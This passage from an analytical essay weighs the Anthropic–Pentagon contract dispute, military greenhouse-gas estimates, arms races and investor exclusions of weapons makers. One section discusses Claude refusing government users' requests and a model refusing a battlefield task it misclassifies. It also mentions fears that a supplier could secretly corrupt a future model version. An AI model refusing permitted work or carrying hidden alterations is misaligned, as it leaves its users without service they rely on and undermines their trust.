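The rulings do not settle whether Anthropic was right to refuse, because neither court decided whether a firm should accept all lawful uses. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Katsas held that it may exclude a supplier whose terms it considers dangerous.

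### What rival firms accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI says the agreement contains limits, and they sound like the ones Anthropic lost its contract for keeping. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his opinion should be discounted somewhat.

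It is unclear why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it punished Anthropic for requesting. It may have liked OpenAI better, but restrictions that sound alike can also differ greatly in what they forbid. Suppose one contract bans mass surveillance of Americans and another bans only mass surveillance of Americans that breaks the law. The second is no stricter than a contract allowing all lawful uses, because the customer had no right to break the law anyway. Amodei was worried about legal surveillance, which only the first contract would forbid.

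Google's classified agreement addresses the same two uses, but legal experts think its wording does not bind the Pentagon. The public has seen few of the eight companies' classified agreements in full, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company obtained a limit that goes beyond the law.

### The democratic argument

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After the appeals judges sided with the Pentagon in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* puts the point in terms of democracy, arguing that officials who are accountable to the American people must make the decisions about how to conduct a war. Step by step, the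 argument runs:

- People whom voters can hold to account should decide how a country uses force.
- Voters can hold a government to account for a war, but not a company.
- A supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part of that decision away from the government.
- Suppliers should therefore let the military use their products for anything lawful.

Amodei accepts the first two steps, at least in outline. He wrote in his statement of 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The two sides disagree about whether a usage restriction is a military decision.

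A firm that rents lorries could refuse to rent any to the army, or rent them on condition that the army does not use them to transport prisoners. It could also rent them without conditions, discover that one is carrying prisoners, and stop the engine by remote control on a mountain road. The firm overrides an officer who is carrying out an operation only in the last case. If it refuses or sets a condition, the army knows the firm's position in advance and can rent prison vans from somebody else.

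The Pentagon had used Claude for about two years under conditions Anthropic set, so an accountable government had decided that Claude was worth having on those terms. When new officials disagreed, they were free to stop buying it. Former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers filed briefs on Anthropic's side in Washington, so some people who have run the American military do not see a usage restriction as a threat to civilian control.

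The argument becomes stronger as suppliers become harder to replace. If one company made every lorry in the country, its conditions would work like laws that nobody had voted for. Only a handful of firms can build the most capable AI models, and a restriction they all adopted could take a real choice away from the government. The government still had a choice in February 2026, when Hegseth could say he had many other vendors. The argument would also be stronger against a firm that let an army grow dependent on its product and then added restrictions during a war.

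Even then, a democracy has better remedies than expecting every supplier to accept whatever terms it is offered. Legislators can pass a law that compels a firm to supply what the country needs, as Congress did with the Defense Production Act. The government would have to use that power openly, the firm could challenge it in court, and voters could judge the result. Hegseth mentioned this power but did not use it.

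### Lawful uses that nobody voted for

The last step of the democratic argument assumes that the law reflects what voters have decided. But a practice is often lawful only because nobody could do it when legislators wrote the rules. Suppose an agency lawfully holds the location records of a million phones. If an analyst needs an hour to work out where one owner sleeps, works and worships, doing this for every owner would occupy 500 analysts for a year, so no legislature had to consider whether to allow it. A language model might do it in a weekend under the same law.

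Someone committed to democracy will answer that Congress should update the law and that a chief executive should not fill the gap with his own opinions. This is a good argument for giving Congress the final word, but it is less convincing about what a firm should do in the years before Congress acts. If the firm refuses to help with the million profiles, legislators can still decide to permit them and the agency can look for another supplier, whereas if it agrees, the agency will have the profiles before any legislator has debated them.

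A firm that is free to limit how its products are used can also set foolish or self-serving limits. For example, a founder who admired a foreign dictator might forbid an army to use his software against that dictator's troops and claim to be acting on conscience. The best protection is for firms to publish their restrictions and the reasons for them, and for armies to have more than one supplier.

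Secrecy also weakens the argument, because voters cannot punish a government for something they never hear about. For years the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a court that met in secret. Almost nobody could challenge the government lawyers' interpretation of the law until a leak made the programme public in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had not authorised the programme.

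Hegseth's handling of Anthropic suggests that oversight can be weak even when a dispute is public. One of the laws he used requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Lin found that he sent the committees six identical notices with no such discussion. The Pentagon's rules also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

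However, a supplier is a poor substitute for this missing oversight, since a firm that cannot see how an army uses its product cannot report misuse. The democratic argument therefore supports the conclusions that a supplier should not keep the power to interrupt an operation and that a government need not buy on terms it dislikes. It does not show that a firm must agree in advance to every use the law does not yet forbid.

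### Whether an army can rely on a restricted model

The Pentagon also argues that soldiers have to know before a battle what their equipment will do. This argument would hold even if Anthropic's restrictions were wise and its motives good. Suppose a crew defending a port uses a model to sort incoming drones by how dangerous they are. If the model classes the task as autonomous killing and refuses, the crew may have only seconds to find another way to do it.

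Such a refusal is possible because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, as well as writing restrictions into contracts. Amodei has said this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas notes that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Nobody can inspect a model and list everything it will refuse. Tests can cover only a sample of situations, and war tends to produce situations that nobody tested.

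A contract can also cause trouble when officers and the supplier disagree about what it allows. They may dispute whether tracking 5,000 phones counts as mass surveillance, or whether a weapon is autonomous if a person has three seconds to cancel its shot. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Katsas cited a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. Contractors build Claude into their own products, so a unit could depend on it without having chosen it. The America First Policy Institute says a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Katsas called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court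 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The evidence before Lin removes some of this worry. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what soldiers type into it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. The refusals government lawyers cited most often were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's part in the overseas operation, but nobody showed that the company tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

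In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. By the summer, the government had changed its case, and its lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

How any model will behave under pressure remains uncertain, and the term Hegseth demanded would do little to reduce that uncertainty. If training has made a model likely to refuse to help with a strike, signing a contract will not change its behavior. The government's own lawyers said the worry about hidden changes applied whatever the contract allowed. An army can reduce the danger by testing models on realistic tasks, refusing updates it has not checked and keeping a second supplier's model ready.

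A defender of the Pentagon could reply that a firm's refusal to sign shows what it is likely to build into its next model. That is a fair reason to prefer a less restrictive supplier for work close to the forbidden uses, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to check invoices.

### Whether limits work

The facts that helped Anthropic in court also show how little power it had to enforce its restrictions, which Lin describes as purely contractual. Claude Gov included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude to profile a million Americans, the company would not have known unless someone told it.

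Such a promise can still have some effect in a large organisation with many lawyers. An official who wants to start a forbidden programme has to get it past colleagues who have read the contract, and one of them may object or go to the press. The Pentagon was determined to remove the restrictions, which is some evidence that they mattered, although Hegseth may have objected to them on principle.

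How much a restriction achieves depends on the buyer, as some invented numbers illustrate. A scrupulous army might have a 2% chance of using a product in a way the seller wants to prevent, and a restriction might stop it 90% of the time. The restriction then lowers the chance by 1.8 percentage points. A ruthless army might have an 80% chance and ignore the restriction 95% of the time, in which case the chance falls by 4 points. If a large, divided institution has a 30% chance and the restriction works half the time, the chance falls by 15 points. This suggests that restrictions do the most good with customers between the two extremes. It is no reason to sell to the ruthless army, which would still have a 76% chance of using the product that way.

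In 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military intelligence unit, the clearest case of a supplier enforcing a limit on use. Microsoft could do this because it ran the services on its own computers and could close an account. But it acted only after press reports about intercepted communications on its servers, and might never have investigated without them. The withdrawal ended Microsoft's part in that work, but the defence ministry kept its other Microsoft services and could take the work elsewhere.

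Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government, shows how a buyer can rule out such a withdrawal in advance. The contract reportedly bans denying service to particular parts of the government, so Google could not cut off the defence ministry alone, even if it found the ministry using its servers as the intelligence unit had used Microsoft's. Google has said the contract is not aimed at sensitive military work, but that assurance does not restrict what the customer does.

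Israel had a legitimate reason to want such a term. A government that keeps hospital and tax records on a foreign company's servers cannot let that company cut off access to them because its staff are angry about a war. But the same term also protects the army's account. Google and Amazon could have asked for a narrower term that guaranteed service to civilian bodies and let the companies end military work after a period of notice.

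A restriction that an army could accept and a supplier could enforce would have to describe conduct that someone can check. For example, a rule against profiling anyone in the United States without a court order for that person is fairly clear, while "no mass surveillance" is vague. Whoever did the checking would need a security clearance. The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the department, could do it. The supplier would give up any power to cut off service during an operation but could end the contract with, say, six months' notice if the inspector found a serious breach. This would address most of the Pentagon's worry about reliability, because soldiers would not have to wait for a company's permission.

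Limits set by legislators would be better still. A restriction in Anthropic's contract applies only to Claude, and the Pentagon escaped it by changing suppliers. If Congress banned the same uses, the ban would apply to any model the Pentagon bought and would have the democratic authority that a company's terms lack. A firm that believes in its restrictions therefore has good reason to lobby for such a law.

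### Whether limits concede too much

Some critics think usage restrictions make military sales look better than they are. These critics can consider Anthropic's restrictions narrow even if they don't share Liguori's objection to ever helping armies kill people.

The surveillance restriction protects only Americans. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, so an operation like the one that led Microsoft to withdraw might not have broken Anthropic's terms, as long as the people under surveillance lived abroad. One reason to treat domestic surveillance as especially dangerous is that a government can use it against the voters and opponents who are supposed to hold it to account. That explains why a firm might forbid domestic surveillance first, but not why it should leave out people abroad, such as a family in Gaza or Tehran, who have no vote in the United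 States and even less protection from American law.

The restriction on autonomous warfare requires a person to take part in the decision to fire, but it doesn't require that the person have time to think. The targeting officer who estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Project Maven's software would have 45 seconds for each. A model that prepares those decisions can contribute heavily to a wrongful strike even when a person formally makes every choice.

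Critics also suspect that two well-publicised refusals distract from everything a firm agrees to do. Anthropic won admirers for its stand, including at rival companies, in the same weeks that the US military was reportedly using Claude to help identify targets in Iran. This is a fair criticism of how people judge companies, but it does not show that the restrictions were a mistake. Forbidding the two worst uses made the sale better if the rest of it was justified. If the rest was wrong, Anthropic should have refused the whole contract, but dropping the restrictions would still have made the sale worse.

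A firm that sells with limits has to justify allowing some uses as well as forbidding others. Anthropic would have to argue that the war in Iran was just and that Claude was accurate enough to help choose targets in it. Its refusal to let Claude fire the weapons would not support either claim.

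## Climate damage and the other costs of military spending

A firm may be satisfied that its customer's wars are just and that its own limits on use are sound, and still face an objection that has nothing to do with targets. Armies burn a lot of fuel and cost a lot of money even when they never fight. Written out in full, the objection has five steps:

- Armed forces emit a large share of the world's greenhouse gases.
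- When governments spend more on armed forces, emissions rise.
- The money would do more good elsewhere.
- A technology sale adds to the spending or to the emissions.
- The seller therefore shares responsibility for the damage.

Most of the research concerns the first two steps, which are about whole countries. A company's responsibility depends mainly on the fourth step, for which there is far less evidence.

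### How much armed forces emit

Campaigners usually say that armed forces cause 5.5% of the world's emissions. The figure comes from Stuart Parkinson, who directs the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, and Linsey Cottrell of the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity. Parkinson and Cottrell (2022), in *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, relied mostly on data from the American, British and German armed forces and scaled it up to the rest of the world:

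Carbon footprint = personnel × base emissions per person × (1 + ratio of vehicle to base emissions) × supply-chain multiplier

North America, for example, has 1.45 million military personnel. Their bases emit 13 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, per person each year, which comes to 19 million tonnes. Aircraft, ships and vehicles add 0.7 times that amount if the ratio is the same as in Germany, or 2.6 times if it is the same as in Britain, bringing the total to between 32 and 68 million tonnes. Multiplying by 5.8 to include emissions from producing equipment and supplies gives roughly 190 to 400 million tonnes.

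This method puts the military share of global emissions at 3.3% to 7.0%. The armed forces' own fuel and electricity account for only about 1.0%, and the rest comes from the multiplier, which is based on one analysis of British military spending. That analysis gave a multiplier of 3.6, which Parkinson and Cottrell raised to 5.8 because the analysis had included only 62% of the forces' own emissions. With the original multiplier, the headline figure would be 3.6%, so the published range understates the uncertainty. The true figure could also be higher, since the estimate leaves out war damage and the extra warming from aircraft exhaust at high altitude.

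The 5.5% is not directly comparable with the 3% for global shipping that CEOBS's *Militaries and conflict* (2026) puts next to it. That comparison makes armies look almost twice as harmful as merchant ships, but the shipping figure covers only the fuel that ships burn, not the steel in their hulls. Parkinson and Cottrell instead compared shipping, at 1.7%, with the armed forces' own emissions, at 1.0%.

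The Pentagon's emissions are better known. Neta Crawford, a political scientist at Oxford, estimates that the US military emitted 1.2 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2001 and 2017, a third of it from fuel for wars. She had to use Department of Energy data because the Pentagon withholds its fuel figures from Congress. The Pentagon's annual emissions have since fallen to 48 million tonnes, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump's defense buildup could fuel global emissions surge, researcher warns*. In the same article, Crawford complains that the government is now hiding fuel data and becoming "a black hole of information".

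Other countries reveal even less. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 exempted armed forces from full reporting of their emissions, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 made such reporting voluntary. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (Kinney, Weir and colleagues, 2025) found only six countries whose reports to the UN that year gave a fair picture of military fuel use: Germany, Hungary, Norway, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Cyprus. Japan, Poland and Türkiye gave no military figures, and the United States filed no report. China, India and Saudi Arabia, which together spent more than $480 billion on their armed forces in 2024, report none of their military emissions. Even a country that follows the rules can leave out what its ships and aircraft emit in international waters and airspace.

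Governments show little sign of closing these gaps. CEOBS found that no country's national climate plan under the Paris Agreement included a promise to cut military emissions. CEOBS also noted in *COP31* (2026) that Türkiye and Australia, the joint hosts of the UN climate conference in November 2026, had scheduled no day on peace, although two earlier conferences had held one.

The first step of the argument therefore holds, but the military share of emissions could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%, depending on what is counted. A large footprint also doesn't prove waste, since hospitals have carbon footprints too. The relevant measure for a supplier is how emissions change when an army buys more.

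### Whether more spending means more emissions

The most careful single-country study, *Reducing U.S. military spending could lead to substantial decreases in energy consumption* (Thombs, Jorgenson and Clark, 2025), found that the Pentagon's energy use from 1975 to 2022 changed more with cuts in US military spending than with increases. In the long run, a 1% cut was associated with a 0.98% fall in energy use (95% confidence interval 0.78% to 1.18%). A 1% increase was associated with a rise of only 0.11%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.02% to 0.24%).

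Thombs and colleagues suggest that cuts make the armed forces close bases and retire old aircraft, while new money often buys more efficient aircraft. They call this explanation largely speculative. Taken literally, their result means that if the budget rose by 10% and then fell back to its original level, the Pentagon would use about 8% less energy than before the rise. That could happen once or twice but not indefinitely. The equations have no separate term for gradual improvements in efficiency, so some of the savings attributed to budget cuts may be savings that better engines would have brought anyway. The equations also leave out the factories that make military equipment, where much of any new money goes.

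In *Military spending rises and greenhouse gas emissions*, Parkinson (2025) tried to include emissions from the factories that supply militaries. He reviewed eleven studies and concluded that an extra $100 billion of military spending a year adds about 32 million tonnes to annual emissions, with a range of 4 to 59 million. For the low end, he multiplied the result for the Pentagon's own energy use by five to allow for suppliers. The high end comes from a formula that converts equipment spending into emissions using data from two companies, Thales and Airbus. He scaled that up as well, because the data left out some of the companies' suppliers.

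The central figure of 32 is simply the midpoint of this range. Five of the eleven studies borrowed their method from one of the others, so the studies agree partly because they share assumptions. Responsible Statecraft's *The US military is about to become a world class polluter* summarises one of them, which estimated that a $150 billion rise in the Pentagon's budget would add 26 million tonnes, or about 17 million per $100 billion. This is roughly half of Parkinson's central figure.

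Another study in his review seems to point to a much larger effect. Dong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Rising military spending jeopardizes climate targets*, found that when the military share of world output rose by one percentage point, the world emitted an extra 0.04 kg of carbon dioxide per dollar of output. Parkinson converts this into about 70 million tonnes a year, but 0.04 kg multiplied by world output of $173 trillion is about 7 billion tonnes, a hundred times as much. That would be around 400 million tonnes per $100 billion of military spending, far outside his range. Military spending alone is unlikely to have such a large effect. More likely, events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised military budgets and disrupted energy supplies at the same time.

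Despite its title, the same study finds that military spending is far below the level that would put climate targets out of reach. Dong and colleagues calculate that the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C would become unattainable by the end of the century if military spending exceeded 12% of world output, compared with 2.5% now.

A single average also hides large differences in what the money buys. Raising soldiers' pay barely changes military emissions, whereas paying for more flying hours increases them at once. If a government orders more submarines than the shipyards can build, much of the money may go into higher prices. More efficient equipment may not reduce emissions much, because planes that are cheaper to fly tend to be flown more. More spending probably does mean more emissions, but how much more depends on what is bought.

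### What wars emit

None of these estimates includes the effects of fighting. The best-studied case is the war in Ukraine. *Climate Damage Caused by Russia's War in Ukraine* (de Klerk, Shlapak and colleagues, 2026) attributes 311 million tonnes of emissions to the war's first four years, about as much as France emits in a year.

| Cause | Emissions over four years (million tonnes) |
| --- | --- |
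| Warfare, mostly fuel | 114.1 |
| Rebuilding | 73.3 |
| Fires in forests and other landscapes | 70.3 |
| Airliners flying around closed airspace | 29.8 |
| Damage to energy infrastructure | 18.6 |
| Refugees' travel | 5.3 |

Some fires would have broken out without the war, so de Klerk and colleagues compared fires near the front with those in similar landscapes and weather elsewhere in Ukraine, and attributed the difference to the fighting. The figure for rebuilding is more of a forecast, because much of the concrete and steel is not yet in place.

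In Gaza, fighting accounts for a much smaller share of total emissions. Queen Mary University of London's *Study highlights the hidden climate cost of the Israel–Gaza war* gives 33.2 million tonnes for the whole war, including future rebuilding, but only about 1.3 million for active military operations. An army that destroys a city can therefore cause far more emissions than its fuel records show.

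These totals should not be added to the effects of military budgets, because war does not increase in proportion to spending. The war in Ukraine happened because Russia invaded. De Klerk and colleagues value the war's climate damage at more than $57 billion, or $185 a tonne, and Ukraine plans to claim compensation for it. That damage is a small part of what is wrong with the invasion. If an aggressor asks a firm for targeting software, the firm has much stronger reasons to refuse than the carbon emissions.

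### What else the money could buy

The opportunity cost of military spending is the value of the best alternative use of the same money. In September 2024 UN member states voiced concern about this cost, and the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to analyse how rising military budgets affect development, as CEOBS's *How increasing global military expenditure threatens SDG 13 on climate action* recounts. According to Kinney and colleagues, his 2025 report noted that 15% of the world's military spending could help close the gap in funding for adapting to climate change. At 2024 levels, that is about $400 billion a year. The International Peace Bureau's *Climate Collateral (2025 update)* calculates that 5% of military spending would yield $135 billion, more than the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised poorer ones for climate action.

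*The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* cites an estimate that the first $204 billion the United States spent on the Iraq War could have halved world hunger and paid for three years of HIV medicines, clean water and childhood immunisation in developing countries.

Governments might not spend the money on the things these figures show it could buy. Brett Clark, who worked on the study of the Pentagon's energy use, told the University of Utah (2025) that military spending generally results in "a massive decrease" in public spending on health, education and the climate. *Do government outlays crowd-out private consumption?* describes how governments might instead raise taxes to pay for weapons and return the money to taxpayers when military spending falls. Taxpayers might then spend the Pentagon's savings on kitchens and holidays, which also have a carbon footprint.

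There is good evidence that military spending sometimes takes money from better uses. The British government announced cuts to foreign aid to fund more defence spending, and the European Union allowed funds meant for climate action and housing to be spent on military purchases. One study in Parkinson's review found that patents for climate technology fell by 10% to 25% after a jump in military spending, probably because military projects drew away money and researchers.

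If the Pentagon cancelled a contract tomorrow, the current US administration would be unlikely to spend the savings on wind farms. Its National Security Strategy rejects "disastrous 'climate change' and 'Net Zero' ideologies", as quoted in *The US military's fatal stance on climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). A future government might spend the money that way, so the opportunity cost of a ten-year contract depends partly on who wins the next elections.

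The comparisons also leave out the security that the spending buys. If every country cut its army by 15% at once, most would probably be about as safe as before, because their rivals would be weaker too, but if Ukraine did it alone, it might lose the war. Opportunity cost is therefore a strong reason for governments to negotiate cuts together and for secure countries to trim equipment they do not need, but a weak reason for a company to refuse to sell to a country under attack.

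A technology firm has more direct control over another opportunity cost, its own engineers' time. If a manager moves ten people from civilian work, such as Sofia Liguori's project on routing electricity, to a military contract, the company gives up that civilian work, and it could choose differently without a government's approval. This counts against the military work only if the engineers would otherwise have done something as valuable, but many of them would have been improving advertisements.

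### Arms races

Military spending can also cost more than a government planned if rivals respond to it. Suppose two countries each react to an extra dollar of the other's spending by adding 50 cents of their own. If one of them spends an extra dollar, the other adds 50 cents, the first responds with 25, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

If two rivals each add 50 cents of military spending for every dollar the other adds, an initial increase of one dollar leads to two dollars of extra spending in total. Both dollars cause emissions and are unavailable for other uses, yet they buy less safety than the first dollar would have bought if the rival had not reacted. The total is ten dollars if each adds 90 cents instead of 50, and one dollar if neither reacts.

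Countries do seem to raise their military budgets in response to one another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that military spending grew by 62% in China, 59% in Taiwan and 118% in Germany between 2016 and 2025. It argues that the United States bears much of the responsibility, because both allies and adversaries respond to what it does, but accepts that Russia's attack on Ukraine was an important reason for NATO countries to rearm. When two countries' budgets rise together, that doesn't show which country prompted the other to spend more, or whether both were reacting to some other threat.

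Similar evidence comes from countries recovering from civil war. *Small and light arms violence reduction as a public health measure* cites research by the economist Paul Collier linking military spending after a civil war with a higher risk of renewed fighting, and takes this to show that the spending causes the violence it is meant to deter. That may be true, but the link could also arise because governments that expect their enemies to attack again buy more weapons. Collier's result should worry a firm selling to a fragile state with recent enemies at home, but it has little relevance to sales to Finland.

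Arms races are probably a more serious concern for technology firms than carbon emissions. Software that finds targets in seconds uses little fuel, but if it frightens a rival country into buying a thousand missiles, its indirect costs could be many times its price. The effect on rivals is smaller for purely defensive products, such as software that shoots down incoming drones, and close to zero for payroll software.

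### One software contract

Suppose a firm sells the Pentagon software for $100 million a year. Parkinson's central estimate works out to 320 tonnes of emissions for every extra $1 million of military spending. If the contract raises total military spending by its full price, it adds 32,000 tonnes a year, or between 4,000 and 59,000 across his range. At $185 a tonne, 32,000 tonnes would cause $5.9 million of damage, about 6% of the contract's price.

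That assumes the Pentagon would not otherwise have spent the money, which is doubtful for most software contracts. Congress sets the budget, and the department divides it up. The large Oracle and Palantir deals, for instance, partly consolidated earlier purchases. If the $100 million comes out of a fixed budget, it should be compared with whatever the department gives up to pay for it.

How the armed forces use the software may matter even more. C3 AI's tool for predicting failures of aircraft parts, for example, could save fuel by reducing emergency flights to deliver spare parts. But it could also keep more aircraft in working order, and the air force might then fly them more. The table assumes emissions of 100 tonnes per $1 million for software and 320 for the average military purchase. The figure for software is invented, and so are the percentages in the last two rows, which assume that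 the new software replaces similar software.

| What happens | Change in emissions (tonnes a year) |
| --- | --- |
| The contract raises total military spending by its full price | +32,000 |
| It replaces average military purchases | −22,000 |
| It replaces similar software | 0 |
| It cuts the Pentagon's own emissions by 0.1% | −48,000 |
| It raises the Pentagon's own emissions by 0.1% | +48,000 |

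A 0.1% change in how much the armed forces fly and drive therefore affects emissions more than the entire footprint of the spending. Probably nobody outside the Pentagon, except perhaps the firm, knows whether that change is an increase or a decrease. A typical software contract could raise or lower emissions, and the effect is probably small.

A contract for AI may do more damage than this, because running large models takes a lot of electricity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the Pentagon's demand for AI has raised energy use in the civilian economy as well, and names OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its suppliers. It notes that the department's use of AI grew by 1,775% in a year, but growth from a very low level can produce such a figure, and the article doesn't estimate the electricity involved. Far fewer people use the Pentagon's AI portal than use the same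 chatbots at home and at work. Military money more plausibly raises energy use by funding research into larger models that everyone then uses, but that effect is even harder to measure.

Even if the true figure is 32,000 tonnes, the firm cannot dismiss it as too small to notice. Each of Glover's bandits took only one bean from each plate, but together they left the villagers hungry. Unlike most of the harms a military supplier may contribute to, though, this one can be undone. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a firm that reliably removes 32,000 tonnes from the air, or prevents someone else from emitting them, has cancelled its contribution.

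### Whether armies save emissions by preventing wars

Defenders of military spending can reply that a strong army deters wars, and that wars emit far more than armies do in peacetime. The war in Ukraine allows a rough test. If an alliance spent an extra $50 billion a year for ten years, Parkinson's central estimate implies that it would add 160 million tonnes of emissions in total. The war has caused 311 million tonnes so far. The extra spending would therefore reduce emissions only if it lowered the chance of a similar war by more than 51 percentage points, which is a large effect to expect.

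Deterrence is therefore a weak argument on climate grounds alone. The argument looks stronger if deterrence prevents a war much larger than the one in Ukraine, and weaker if the spending sets off an arms race that makes war more likely. Parkinson says there is evidence for both effects and leaves the debate open.

But governments do not build armies to cut emissions. If the same spending lowered the chance of such a war by only five percentage points, it would add about 144 million tonnes of emissions overall, causing $27 billion in damage at $185 a tonne. Many people would accept that damage for a one-in-twenty chance of sparing a country what Ukraine has suffered. The case is stronger for a country already under attack. Ukraine cannot wait for electric tanks, and few people would argue that it should have surrendered to avoid the emissions from fighting.

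Necessity can justify emissions that help defend people, but not waste, because an army should avoid climate damage, like other harms, where it can. The World Economic Forum (2025) argues that the choice between rearmament and the green transition is a false one, and that rising military budgets should speed up green technology. The two aims sometimes coincide. A review of Crawford's work in The New York Review of Books points out that a base with solar panels needs fewer fuel convoys, which enemies like to attack. But the aims can also conflict. The World Economic Forum itself notes that Sweden has paused important wind farms because they might interfere with military radar.

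The larger emissions savings would come from smaller armed forces. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the United States can make significant cuts in emissions only by giving up its pursuit of military superiority. Climate damage is a further reason to shrink the American military for anyone who already thinks it is larger than its citizens' security requires, but someone who thinks it is barely adequate will see the emissions as necessary for safety.

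### Whether the argument singles out technology firms

The five steps apply to any company that sells to the military. A caterer with a $100 million contract to feed soldiers adds as much to military spending as a software company with a contract of the same size, and the caterer's beef may well cause more emissions than the software company's servers. Critics who object to the software but not the meals are therefore not really objecting to carbon emissions. They may be worried about what the software does to people, which is a better reason to object.

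The argument also applies to civilian customers. A cloud company that turned down the navy because of its emissions would have to explain why it still serves airlines and oil companies. It could answer that airlines provide travel while warships threaten people, but then it would be judging customers by how they use the fuel, so the case against the navy would again depend on whether it protects or endangers people.

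Taxpayers fund all military spending, but Lepora and Goodin argue that only people who contribute voluntarily are complicit. Taxpayers may go to prison if they refuse to pay, while a supplier can decline a contract. A software company that sells to the military is therefore more responsible than the people whose taxes pay it, but no more responsible than any other willing supplier.

But some technology firms also campaign for larger military budgets, which can affect total spending in a way that a single contract rarely does. Suppose a firm's lobbying has a 1% chance of persuading a legislature to spend an extra $10 billion a year. On average, that adds $100 million a year to military spending and, on Parkinson's central estimate, 32,000 tonnes to emissions. The $100 million software contract would add as much only if all of it were new spending.

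## How investors' moral stances shape what firms build

A firm needs money to develop something for the army to buy, and much of that money comes from investors. Some investors have an exclusion, a rule against holding or funding a class of companies such as weapons makers. Others seek out weapons makers to back. Campaigners on both sides tend to treat two questions as one: whether an investor does wrong by owning part of a weapons maker, and whether the company would build anything different without that investor.

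### Whether the investor's hands are clean

Suppose a teachers' pension fund owns $1 million of shares in a missile maker. It bought them from another investor, so the company received no money from the purchase and will not directly lose any when the fund sells. The fund profits from missiles, but profiting from a wrong without contributing to it does not make someone complicit.

A teacher may still have a good reason to want the fund to sell. Her pension grows when missile orders rise, often because a war has broken out, and she may not want to gain from that. If she has opposed war all her life, owning the shares conflicts with her integrity much as the weapons job conflicted with George's. This reason can justify selling the shares even if the sale has no effect on the company, but it doesn't entitle her to say that she has prevented any missiles from being made.

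Someone who buys newly issued shares helps fund the company's work as well as profiting from it, because the company receives the money and can use it to hire engineers. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, nearly always invest this way, so their managers need to ask who will use the product and how, much as the company does.

### How a refusal could reach the engineers

Investors who exclude a listed company can raise its cost of capital, the return that investors require before they fund it. If enough investors refuse to hold the shares, the price falls until others are willing to buy. A company that could have raised $100 million by selling 10 million shares at $10 must then sell 12.5 million at $8, which leaves the existing owners with less of the business. The higher required return also makes the company turn down some projects it would otherwise have accepted.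 If a drone factory costs $100 million and returns $113 million a year later, the company builds it when investors require 12% but not when they require 14%.

Investors who object to military sales can keep their shares and press the board instead of selling. The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) recommend this in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, because when an investor sells for moral reasons, the votes usually go to someone who cares less. But at some technology companies, most shareholders have little power. The two founders of Google hold most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, so the other shareholders could not make it drop a military contract even if they all agreed.

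Venture funds, which invest in young companies, get their money from limited partners such as pension funds, universities and insurers. A fund's agreement with these partners may forbid it to invest in weapons.

Founders who know about these agreements may choose to build products that more funds can back. For example, two engineers who could make either a drone that drops grenades or one that inspects power lines may choose the second. This effect is very hard to measure because no investor has to turn them down.

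### What exclusion does to the cost of capital

The effect on listed companies is easier to estimate. In a presentation with the same title as their article, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give an approximate formula:

Extra cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × V × [γ ÷ (1 − γ)] × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset, historically about 6% a year. V is the excluded companies' share of the stock market's total value. γ (gamma) is the fraction of investors' wealth that follows the exclusion, so γ ÷ (1 − γ) is the amount of excluding money that other investors must replace for each dollar they have. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns on excluded shares and all other shares. If the two always moved together, ρ would be 1 and the extra cost would be zero, because other investors would lose nothing by swapping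 one kind for the other.

Berk and van Binsbergen apply the formula to American companies left out of FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. With V at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93, the extra cost is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If γ is 33%, the highest estimate from the responsible-investment industry, the extra cost is only about 11 basis points. They conclude that socially responsible investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that companies joining the index had an average price rise of 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

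Defence companies are a much smaller part of the market. The table is based on purely illustrative assumptions that they make up 2% of the market's value and that their shares have a correlation of 0.7 with the rest.

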